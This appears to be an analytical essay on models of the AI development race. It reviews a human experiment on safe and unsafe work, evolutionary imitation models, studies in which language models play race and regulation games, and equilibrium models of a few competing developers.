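Each participant played a company competing with one other participant for "technological supremacy". In each round, both chose at the same time between safe work, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe work, which moved them forward 1.5. They earned the same amounts per round as developers in the baseline's worked example. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it averaged nine rounds. Whoever had taken more steps won 100 points, worth £2,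 and tied players split the points.

The maximum setback risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment. A player's risk was this maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had been unsafe, and a player who had a setback lost everything they had earned in the race.

The rules differ from the baseline in ways that affect the results. Both players race for the same number of rounds, so unsafe work cannot bring the prize sooner, and only players who win or tie can suffer a setback. The prize is also worth only about three times what the market pays over an average race, compared with 25 times in the worked example.

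The table shows the average points a player earns over a whole race if each player is either always safe or always unsafe.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Safe against unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe against safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At 10 per cent, unsafe work gives a player a higher payoff whether the rival is safe or unsafe. At 60 and 90 per cent, there are two equilibria, one with both players safe and one with both unsafe. If these were the only strategies, safety would be risk-dominant above 66 per cent, so imitation would favour unsafe work at 60 per cent and safe work at 90 per cent.

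### Two hypotheses that failed

From the second round on, players chose unsafe work 56 per cent of the time, whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had expected safer choices at the higher risk. The published test implies a margin of error of about six percentage points, or somewhat more because paired players influence each other. The higher risk may therefore have had a small effect, but it did not switch players from mostly unsafe to mostly safe work.

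They also expected people's attitudes to risk to predict their choices. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. Those who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to work unsafely. Pham and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a correlation of −0.015 between choosing riskier gambles and working unsafely.

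Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent treatment after seeing that participants did not behave as their first model predicted. Participants in this treatment chose unsafe work 64 per cent of the time. The difference from each of the other treatments was just significant (p = 0.049, against the conventional threshold of 0.05). One figure caption reverses the direction of this difference.

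This comparison is weak evidence that risk matters, because the treatments ran at different times and attracted different people. About 69 per cent of participants in the 10 per cent treatment were from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent treatment. In regressions that control for nationality, sex, age and risk attitude, the difference between treatments is not significant.

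### Following the rival and falling behind

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han ran an exploratory analysis, looking for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs.

The clearest pattern is that players tended to work unsafely after their rival had done so. The odds of an unsafe choice were then about 1.9 times as high (a coefficient of about 0.6), so a 50 per cent chance of working unsafely would become about 65 per cent. This estimate applies to players who had worked safely in the previous round. The association appears to be stronger for those who had worked unsafely.

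The size of the effect depends on the statistical model. The preregistered regression allows some pairs to be more unsafe than others throughout the race. In that regression, a rival's unsafe move multiplies the odds of an unsafe response by only 1.3, and the result narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). Players may therefore have responded to how the whole race had gone, not just to the last move. The direction of the effect still fits the conditionally safe strategy. Fernández Domingos and Han note that people often reciprocate similarly in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

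The evidence on race position is much weaker. In the simplest regressions, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to work unsafely. Players who were behind were more likely to do so only in regressions that let the effect of position vary with the previous round's moves, and then only after some combinations of moves. When both players had just worked safely, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe work, but this result is significant only if the regression includes the player's first move (p = 0.048 with it, p = 0.113 without).

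The next table, calculated from the published coefficients, shows how being half a step behind, rather than level, changes the odds of an unsafe choice. Half a step is the gap that opens when one player is unsafe for one round and the other is safe. A value above 1 means the player who is behind is more likely to work unsafely.

| Moves in the previous round | First move left out | First move included |
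|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Both unsafe | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The study's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, overstates the result. Falling behind goes with more unsafe work mainly when both players have just been safe, and even then the effect is small. If the player has just been unsafe, falling behind goes with less unsafe work. "Drives" also implies causation, but the experiment didn't randomly assign players to be ahead or behind. People inclined to unsafe work tend to get ahead because unsafe work is faster, which could hide a real effect of position or create a false one. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the coefficients as causal effects. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would be a more direct test.

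Players who began with unsafe work had about 1.2 to 1.3 times the odds of choosing it later, although the association was not significant in the fullest regression.

Together, these patterns explain little of what people did. Pham and colleagues trained a model to predict each choice from both players' last moves, the gap between the players, the risk and the round number. It scored 54 per cent on an accuracy measure where guessing would score 50.

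### Fitting an evolutionary model

Fernández Domingos and Han next asked whether imitation in a population could produce the same behaviour. Their model has 100 players and uses the Fermi rule with mutation. They added a strategy called "conditionally antisocial safe" (CAS) to the three baseline strategies because many participants started unsafe and later responded to their rival. CAS opens with an unsafe move and then copies the rival.

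When selection is strong (β = 2) and mutation is low (0.02), the leading strategy is "always unsafe" at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, CAS at 60 per cent and conditional safety at 90 per cent. The change from "always unsafe" to CAS hardly affects behaviour, because two CAS players never take precautions against each other. Pham and colleagues reconstructed the model and found that it predicts 99, 98 and 2 per cent unsafe work at these three risk levels.

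"Always safe" does badly even at 90 per cent. In a race of nine rounds, a CAS player facing an "always safe" rival plays unsafe once and finishes half a step ahead. Its setback risk is only 10 per cent, so it averages about 99 points, compared with 59 if it played safe in every round.

Conditional safety leads at 90 per cent partly because the rules spare losers from setbacks. Against an "always unsafe" rival, it falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there. Over nine rounds it earns 16.6 points and is sure to keep them. Its rival wins the prize but averages only 11.8, because it usually loses everything to a setback. If the loser also faced a setback risk for its unsafe rounds, conditional safety would average about 3.3. That is less than the 6.8 that unsafe players get from one another, so a population of unsafe players could stop it from spreading.

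These sharp predictions are far from the observed shares of 64, 56 and 56 per cent. To fit the data better, Fernández Domingos and Han raised the mutation rate to 0.05 and found that the best fit then required very weak selection (β = 0.01). At that value, a player has only a 0.62 probability of copying someone who earned 50 points more.

With so much noise, a close fit is easy to get. If all four strategies were equally common, exactly half of all moves would be unsafe, because each strategy has an opposite that swaps safe and unsafe moves. Noise keeps the strategies close to equally common, which already puts the model's share of unsafe moves near the share people chose. Selection has to account for only the remaining few percentage points.

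Imitation with a lot of noise is compatible with the average behaviour in the three treatments, but the fit does not show that participants imitated successful players, because each played a single race and never saw what players in other pairs earned. Fernández Domingos and Han also chose the fourth strategy after seeing how people played, so the model's agreement with the same data is not an independent test. The third treatment comes closer to an independent test, because the revised model predicted a clearer difference at low risk before they ran it. The difference was in the predicted direction, but the change in participants could also explain it. A stronger test would fit the model to some pairs and check whether it predicts other pairs' moves better than a simple rule such as "usually do what your rival just did".

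### Can a language model follow the race?

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues reported the same experiment with language models as players. They first tested whether a model could follow the game, arguing that its moves would mean little otherwise. They asked it 41 kinds of question in different wordings and collected 685 answers.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
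| Work out the final score | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a round | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

The model could state the rules but not reliably apply them over several rounds. When the questions included the result of the relevant calculation, overall accuracy rose from 52 to 76 per cent.

However, the audited model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba that was not among the seven in the main comparison. The audit shows that a language model can produce plausible moves without being able to track the race, but not whether this is true of the seven, some of which are far more capable.

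### Seven models, seven ways to race

The main comparison covers three Gemini models from Google, two small GPT models from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. The models raced in pairs, with each model playing both sides. The table gives the share of unsafe choices for the five models with published figures at each risk level, based on ten races per cell. The figures for people exclude the first round.

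| Maximum risk | People | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 83.8% | 100% | 100% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 62.6% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

The Gemini models became safer as the risk rose, while the two GPT models hardly responded to it. Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, making unsafe moves almost every time at low risk and almost never at high risk. This pattern also gives a pair of players the highest payoff, since two unsafe players get slightly more than two safe ones at 10 per cent risk and far less at 90 per cent. Over the first five rounds, an average of 33 per cent of Opus 5's moves were unsafe, compared with 22 per cent of Sonnet 5's.

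GPT-5.4-nano comes closest to the human averages, but its rival's last move barely helps predict its next one, whereas among people that move is the best available predictor. The rival's last move seems to predict Opus 5's next move well, but this doesn't show that Opus 5 is reacting to its rival. Both sides of the race are the same model facing the same risk, so they make similar moves whether or not either responds to the other.

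Pham and colleagues conclude that people are more diverse than the models. When they sorted the first five rounds into eleven common patterns, the races people played covered all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. Some loss of variety is to be expected, because the human sample is 340 individuals and each model's sample is repeated runs of one system with the same instructions. A simulated industry in which every developer is the same model would therefore be a poor substitute for a population of different companies, even if the model matched the human average.

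Only the two GPT models took part in races of three to five players. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. The baseline predicts that each extra competitor makes unsafe work more attractive. These results neither confirm nor refute that prediction, because adding players also lengthened the instructions and changed the payoffs per round, and there was no matching two-player condition.

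GPT-5-nano played unsafely 33 per cent of the time when it was last in these larger races and 20 per cent when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the instructions described its company's executive as a risk-taker, it played unsafely less often when last (50 per cent) than when leading (63 per cent). Pham and colleagues suspect that this happened because frequent unsafe play puts a company in the lead, a problem that also affects the human data.

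### The effect of wording

Pham and colleagues tested whether Qwen's choices in the race depend on the story used to describe it. They used eight stories with identical rules and payoffs, so a player that understood the race would make the same choices in all of them. In the technology story, Qwen never worked unsafely at any risk level, but in some of the others it did so about a third of the time.

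They also replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. When P meant safe, six of the stories changed how the model played compared with having no story, but none did when Q meant safe. The model had failed the comprehension test for this version, getting only 12.5 per cent of its state updates right, so these results are better evidence of how it responds to words than of its strategy.

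Telling a language model what kind of executive runs its company had a much larger effect than changing the setback risk usually did. In five of the seven main models, switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's own risk attitudes made almost no difference in the same game, but the two results are not directly comparable, because people's attitudes were inferred from their choice of gamble, while the language models were told how to behave. If a company let AI agents make such decisions, its instructions to them could matter more than the incentives in the race models.

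### Language models as users, developers and regulators

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues applied the same approach to Alalawi and colleagues' regulation game in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025). The same language model played the user, the developer and the regulator, with no communication between them. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and newer models have since replaced both.

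In the evolutionary model, the more promising remedy was conditional trust, where users adopt a product only if its regulator enforces the rules. When language models played single-round games, conditional trust led to more adoption, safer development and more enforcement with GPT-4o. With Mistral Large, however, users refused the product, developers skipped precautions and regulators were lax, even when enforcement reduced the regulators' payoff only slightly.

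The results changed again when the same three players played for ten rounds. When GPT-4o played the roles, developers and regulators cooperated at first but less over time, while users showed little trust throughout. With Mistral Large, trust and compliance dipped and then recovered, and conditional trust no longer led mainly to refusal.

Buscemi and colleagues also gave one player at a time a personality, such as a cautious user or a strict regulator. They did this only in single-round games with conditional trust, cheap enforcement and harmful unsafe products. GPT-4o had tended toward trust and safe work in these games when no player had a personality. When one player had a personality, most of its games ended in refusal to trust, unsafe work and lax regulation, as Mistral Large's did.

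They warn in their abstract that conditional trust may damage the "social pact" among the three parties. In single-round games, Mistral Large's behavior matched this warning but GPT-4o's was the opposite, so the experiment gives a regulator little reason to avoid this remedy. Balabanova and colleagues used the same two language models for their game with journalists. Neither study mixed the models within a game, so neither shows how a trusting model would fare against a distrustful one.

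Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models reflect public distrust of AI companies and regulators found in their training data. The payoffs do not explain why Mistral Large refuses when an unsafe product still has some value to the user. In that case, a conditional user gains something whenever the regulator enforces the rules and loses nothing otherwise, so refusing is never better. The model may not have calculated the payoff of each choice, and asking it to do so before choosing would help to distinguish this explanation from distrust.

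## Whether imitation describes a race among a few developers

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han could not show whether developers imitate successful competitors. There are reasons to doubt that developers of the most advanced AI do. The race models usually have about 100 developers, who copy those that earn more and keep racing indefinitely, but Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two real AI races, one between "around a handful of companies" and one between two superpowers.

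These few developers also anticipate and negotiate, whereas developers in the baseline model have no expectations about how the race will end and cannot ask anyone to slow it down. Six companies signed a joint accord in September 2026. IFP, an American think tank, reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

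Han and colleagues accept part of this objection in their 2026 review, writing that evolutionary game theory "largely abstracts away from the cognitive mechanisms that generate behaviour". Some evolutionary models include players who recognise others' intentions or consider what would have happened if they had acted differently, but most of that work is about cooperation in general. The baseline race model has no such players, although Han and colleagues called it "directly useful for policy makers" in their preprint.

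### The case for imitation

Economists have long argued that firms imitate. In 1950 Armen Alchian pointed out that a firm that cannot foresee the results of its choices cannot maximise its profit, but it can copy firms that have visibly succeeded. He added that competition can produce sensible behaviour even if nobody calculates. He imagined travellers who leave Chicago on random roads, only one of which has petrol stations. The travellers who get far will all be on that road, though none of them knew about the petrol. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed this view in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), in which firms follow routines and, when results disappoint them, look for new ones, often by copying rivals.

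Safety testing is a good candidate for such a routine. Nobody can calculate precisely how much another month of tests would reduce the risk of an unfamiliar kind of failure, so a laboratory may well look at how long its competitors test. Investors can also select among developers. If they finance whichever developer is fastest, unsafe work will become more common even if no developer copies another.

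Selection requires variety, though, and a group of five travellers is less likely than a group of thousands to include someone who takes the right road. If one of five laboratories closes, possibly for reasons unrelated to safety, the industry loses a fifth of its routines. Alchian's point about uncertainty still applies to the largest AI companies, but his point about selection is much weaker for them.

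### Thresholds for a small population

Even if a few developers do imitate one another, the thresholds for 100 developers do not apply to them. Han and colleagues state the condition for risk dominance in a large population, but the exact ratio of the two fixation probabilities gives a condition for any population size *Z*. In a short race, counting only the prize, imitation favours safety if

*p_r* > 1 − (*Z* − 2) / [*s* · (3*Z* − 2)].

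For large *Z*, this threshold approaches the familiar 1 − 1/(3*s*). The table gives the threshold for *s* = 1.5, along with the risk above which a single unsafe developer earns less than its safe competitors.

| Developers in the population | One unsafe developer earns less than the others above | Imitation favours safety above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
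| 3 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 2 | Never | Never |

The group threshold stays at 0.33, so the dilemma zone grows as the population shrinks. With two developers, the zone covers every risk above 0.33. Market income changes this only slightly. In the worked example, imitation between two developers favours safety only when the risk exceeds 0.996.

These developers still race in pairs. If everyone in the population competes for the same prize instead, unsafe developers earn more than safe ones at any risk short of certain failure, so imitation never favours safety, whether there are two laboratories or ten.

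A small population also makes the outcome less certain, because a few chance events can change everyone's conduct. At a risk of 0.75 and with β at 0.01, a population of 100 whose members can only be always safe or always unsafe is unsafe 96 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for a population of five.

In a long race without monitoring, the number of developers matters less. The risk above which "always safe" prevails over "always unsafe" rises from 0.64 with 100 developers to 0.67 with five and 0.75 with two. The threshold for conditional safety stays at 0.5 for any population larger than two, if the setback risk applies to everyone. A conditionally safe developer and an unsafe one behave almost identically when they meet, so neither gets ahead.

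### Why copying rewards harm to rivals

Suppose three developers race in pairs at a risk of 0.8, with the worked example's payoffs. If all are safe, each averages 51. If one drops its precautions, its average falls to 30.5, but the averages of the other two fall further, to 25.8, because each of them races the unsafe developer half the time. The other two are then more likely to copy the unsafe developer than it is to copy them, even though it lowered its own average by dropping its precautions.

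Among 100 developers, the same switch would barely affect the others, who would still average 50.5 and would see the unsafe newcomer as a failure.

Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, described this effect in general. In a finite population, a player with a stable strategy is "spiteful", meaning that it acts to reduce its competitors' payoffs as well as to raise its own. This effect is stronger in smaller populations. The players don't need to feel spite, because copying depends on the difference between two payoffs, and a developer can widen that difference by lowering the other developer's payoff.

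The same effect appears in ordinary markets. *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1997) studies firms that sell an identical product, choose how much to produce and copy whichever firm earned the most. In a market with three firms, where production is free and the price is 120 minus total output, each firm earns 900 if all produce 30, and none can gain by changing its output alone. If one produces 40 instead, the price falls from 30 to 20. That firm earns 800 and the other two earn 600, so they copy it. Once all three produce 40, the price is zero and no firm earns anything. If each produced 20, each would earn 1,200.

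Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007), in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, had students play this market in groups of three for 60 rounds. The students saw what the others produced and earned, but did not know how output determined profit. They could choose an output of up to 40 and produced about 34 on average. Their profits were about 40 per cent below the equilibrium level of 900.

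The experiment also tested a weakness in the theory. If one firm has slightly lower fixed costs, others may copy it even when its output is a mistake, because it still earns the most. In theory, this could lead the market to any output. An AI company with cheaper chips might similarly attract imitators regardless of its safety practices. In the experiment, however, giving one player a hidden bonus did not significantly change how intensely the players competed.

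According to Apesteguia and colleagues, earlier experiments found that players who knew just enough to work out their best reply approached the equilibrium, while those who could also see their rivals' choices and profits competed harder. Publicity about which laboratory is winning could therefore make an AI race less safe, at least if it doesn't also harm developers who work unsafely. But an AI company knows far more about its business than students who don't know the rules of a game and have little to guide them except each other's results.

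Playing for longer can reverse the result. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2015), in *From imitation to collusion*, extended the game to 1,200 rounds. Competition became very intense within 50 rounds, but output began to fall after about 100 and eventually dropped far below the equilibrium level. In an earlier version of the study, also titled *From Imitation to Collusion*, Weidenholzer, Friedman and colleagues (2012) report that pairs of firms came close to the output that maximises their joint profit, and groups of three often moved a long way towards it. Their analysis suggests that players stopped copying the most profitable firm and began to punish and forgive each other.

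Among sellers of an ordinary product this is collusion, which harms customers, but among AI developers the equivalent would be mutual restraint. Having few competitors therefore makes it more rewarding to harm a rival but also easier to reach an understanding with one. The students needed about 100 rounds of feedback to reach theirs, and a race with a single decisive finish might not provide that much.

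Relative payoffs can matter for states too. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013) applies Schaffer's concept to small groups of countries that can share resources peacefully or fight over them. Players with evolutionarily stable preferences reject some peaceful divisions that players in an ordinary equilibrium would accept. Governments may not have such preferences, but a government that mainly wants to stay ahead of its rival would behave much like an imitator.

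### Players who look ahead

Two developers who care only about their own earnings can do much better than two imitators. At a risk of 0.75, neither gains by cutting corners if it expects the other to be safe, even though cutting corners would hurt the rival more than itself. They can therefore keep an agreement to be safe without penalties at any risk above the best-reply threshold of 0.67. Two imitators at a risk of 0.75 would almost always end up unsafe, earning 19.3 each instead of 51.

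The advice on mergers also depends on whether developers imitate or deliberate. If five far-sighted developers compete for one prize, safe development can be self-sustaining only above a risk of 0.87. If mergers reduce their number to two, the threshold falls to 0.67. If developers imitate each other instead, mergers make no difference, because unsafe developers always earn more than safe ones in the same race.

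However, a developer with foresight will still choose unsafe work if it distrusts its rival. Below 0.67, an agreement without penalties would also fail if there were only one race.

If more races of the same kind will follow, the threat that a rival will work unsafely in them can act as the penalty. At a risk of 0.6, cutting corners against a safe rival raises a developer's average from 51 to 61 once, then lowers it to 30.8 in every later race. The threat is enough to deter this if each developer values the next race at least a third as much as the present one. At a risk of 0.4, each would have to value it about nine tenths as much. Far-sighted developers could therefore stay safe through much of the dilemma zone without a regulator, provided that no single race decides the whole competition.

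### Disasters nobody has seen yet

In the race models, developers can compare expected payoffs, but real developers can observe only results. For example, at a risk of 0.75, one in four unsafe developers with a safe rival earns 152.4 and the other three earn nothing.

Which behaviour spreads then depends on whom developers look at. In the baseline model they pick another developer at random, so at this risk they would mostly see failures. In Vega-Redondo's model they look at the most successful one. If five unsafe developers have each raced a safe rival, there is a 76 per cent chance that at least one has avoided a setback and so earned more than anyone else. Even at a risk of 0.9 the chance is 41 per cent. Copying the most successful developer can therefore spread unsafe work at risks where the published model favours safety.

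Imitation can also mislead developers when disasters are rare but severe. In the baseline model, a disaster takes only what the developer has gained, so a rare one reduces average earnings only slightly. At a risk of 5 per cent, unsafe work against a safe rival still averages about 145 per round, and copying it raises a developer's earnings. If a disaster also left the developer with a debt of 3,000 per round, unsafe work would lose about 5 per round on average, while safe work would still earn 51. Yet a developer that had watched ten unsafe competitors would have a 60 per cent chance of having seen no disaster, in which case all ten would appear to be doing well.

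A developer that plans ahead can take such a loss into account if it has a reasonable estimate of the risk. Liability therefore affects planners and imitators differently. *The Suicide Region* (2025), which models the race to human-level AI as a decision about when to invest, concludes that the race can stop only if developers bear the losses from ruin themselves, and derives the amount of private liability that would make waiting worthwhile again. Planners could respond to a law imposing that liability as soon as it passed, but imitators would respond only after a developer had paid. If the first disaster was large enough, there might be no later race in which they could act differently.

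### A race that happens once

Developers also need a finished race before they can copy each other's strategies. The baseline model compares average earnings over a whole race, so developers in the worked example have no results to compare until round 67, when the first unsafe developer finishes. If the prize is a lasting lead in human-level AI, the contest is over by then.

It is uncertain whether such a lead would last. RAND, an American research organisation, asks when an early lead would bring lasting economic dominance and when only temporary gains. In one view it describes, rivals can invest and imitate, so early advantages tend to erode. There would then be later races, and developers could learn from the first one. If the lead does last, imitation can at most explain the habits that developers bring from earlier races, such as the races to release chatbots and coding assistants.

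Developers might instead copy one another during the race, judging success by signs such as sales. This would change the results, because in the worked example, when there is no monitoring, an unsafe developer earns more from the market whatever its rival does. If developers compared only this income, unsafe work would spread, however high the risk of a setback, until setbacks began to occur.

The stationary distribution raises a further problem, because a takeover among 100 developers at a risk of 0.75 could take billions of years. Takeovers are much faster with five developers and β still at 0.1. An unsafe newcomer then takes over a safe population in about three of every eight attempts, and a safe newcomer takes over an unsafe population in about one of every 264.

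Suppose that each of the five developers spontaneously changes its policy once every ten years, so that one of them does so every two years. Ignoring the time that copying takes, a safe industry would then last about five years and an unsafe one about 530. If a round is a month, a safe race takes a little over eight years. Safety could easily break down within that time, but an industry that started unsafe would almost certainly stay unsafe. The long-run figure, unsafe 99 per cent of the time, is the same for both starting points. The objection about timescale therefore still applies to small populations, but mainly to recovery from unsafe work.

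### Where imitation fits better

Imitation is more plausible in markets with many developers that race repeatedly and can see one another's results. Han describes the model as a race to deploy an AI product "in some domain X", which could be medical transcription, customer service or fraud detection. Hundreds of start-ups compete in such markets and often copy each other's methods, and their founders move from one product to the next. Developers are also more likely to hear about another's failure in time to learn from it.

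The models may also suit the spread of professional norms, such as how long to test a product or whether to publish the results. Engineers carry these norms from one employer to the next, and small companies often copy larger ones without calculating the value of doing so. The population of imitators can then be much larger than the number of companies in any one race.

The short-race results are harder to apply to such markets, because many of them can support several successful products. In their 2026 review, Han and colleagues acknowledge that existing models concentrate on races with a single winner, although open-source and commercial AI models can coexist and serve different customers. The short-race results probably fit best where start-ups repeatedly compete to dominate small markets. The race to human-level AI may offer a much larger prize, but it has too few developers and may finish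 only once. The long-race results fit markets with several lasting products, where the number of developers also matters less.

### What equilibrium models supply

For a few large developers, equilibrium models can answer questions that imitation models leave out, such as how developers use information about each other. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* describes the 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman as a static game with any number of players. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman solved it under three assumptions about what the players know. They found that knowing more about one another's capabilities can make the race more dangerous. Such knowledge has no effect in the baseline imitation model.

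Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching human-level AI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays success. Splitting the industry's resources among more firms leads them to put more into speed, which raises both the pace and the risk. Unlike developers in the baseline race, these firms can choose how much to put into safety.

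The model also has a critical market size. In markets smaller than this, firms expect to gain from achieving human-level AI, but in larger ones they race even though its expected value is negative. In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Imitators could also race to their collective loss, but they wouldn't know they were doing so.

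More resources per firm always bring human-level AI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical size. With few firms, extra resources can leave more money for safety as well as speed. The researchers therefore suggest that limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain may sometimes work better than restricting computing power. This advice cannot be tested in the baseline race model, because its developers have no budget to divide.

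These models also make strong assumptions, namely that a firm knows how its choices affect the risk and can predict how its rivals will respond. Weidenholzer and colleagues report that players in the long market experiment never learned their best reply, even though they eventually learned to cooperate. People may therefore come to cooperate with their rivals without copying the most successful one or solving for an equilibrium.

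Competitors' responses to a safety pledge could help distinguish imitation from deliberation. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to moving more slowly and safely gives its competitors a reason to slow down too. According to UChicago Harris, the researchers also think firms may ask for regulation because common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. Imitators would slow down only after seeing that the company that made the pledge earned more than they did. If competitors slow down soon after a credible pledge, before anyone can know whether it raises earnings, they are probably not imitating a higher earner.
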